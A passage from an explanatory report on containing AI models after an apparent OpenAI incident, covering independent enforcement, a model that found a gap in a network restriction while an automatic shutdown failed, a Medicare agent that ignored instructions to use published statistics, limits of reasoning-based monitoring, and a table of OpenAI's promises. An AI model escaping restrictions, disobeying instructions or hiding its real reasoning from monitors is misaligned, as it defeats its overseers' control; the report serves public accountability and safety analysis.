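### Containment that does not depend on the model

Aviv Nahum, chief executive of Above Security, told Smalley and Greig that a developer should not make the thing it is trying to contain "responsible for containing itself". He called for strong isolation and independent enforcement.

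Safety training and standing instructions work only if the model follows them. The Medicare agent was supposed to use published statistics but did not. A network block does not depend on the model following instructions. Nahum's company sells security, but this principle is long established in his field, and OpenAI's move to offline training follows it.

The September escape shows the limits of the principle. The network restriction and the automatic shutdown were both independent of the model, but the model found a gap in the restriction, and the shutdown failed for reasons unrelated to the model's persuasiveness or intentions. OpenAI has since drawn a similar conclusion about Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports the company's view, published on 18 November, that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable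 models.

OpenAI therefore combines isolation with monitoring. It now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools, including evaluations like the Hugging Face ones, which had gone unmonitored. But monitoring that reads a model's written reasoning depends more on the model than a network block does, because it works best when the model writes down what it is really doing. Records of the requests an agent sends are harder for it to misrepresent. For protecting a government website, a network block is still more valuable than monitoring because it can prevent the first harmful request.

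### Which promises OpenAI had kept by December 2026

| Promise | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Send Kwon to the parliamentary hearing | Kept on 6 October |
| Block live internet access in the research environments | OpenAI says it has done this, and in October it described fully offline training |
| Expand monitoring | OpenAI says it now covers all internal use of models with tools. It is unclear whether it has fixed the automatic shutdown |
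| Close the September gap and do more red-teaming before resuming training | OpenAI says it did both. It is unclear whether anyone outside the company checked |
| Notify affected organisations promptly and directly | OpenAI had notified more than 100 by early October, but it is unclear how quickly it did so |
| Review agents' activity back to November 2025 | Under way in October, with no announced end date |
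| Set up an Australian task force | Announced. It is unclear whether it has begun work |
| Support the affected agencies and help pay for cyber defence | No public details of the support, the sum or the recipients |

OpenAI made the most progress on changes to its own systems, where it had strong reasons to act and did not need anyone else's agreement. Outsiders can verify almost none of these changes.

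Progress on the Australian promises is harder to see. PM&C found that OpenAI had been constructive, which is some evidence that the agencies were getting help. In November ministers accepted a recommendation to engage with "OpenAI's Australian Taskforce". That suggests officials expected the task force to go ahead, but not that it had produced anything. Ten weeks is a short time to recruit a panel and write recommendations, but OpenAI could have said by then who would sit on the task force and how much of the US$1 billion Australia would get.
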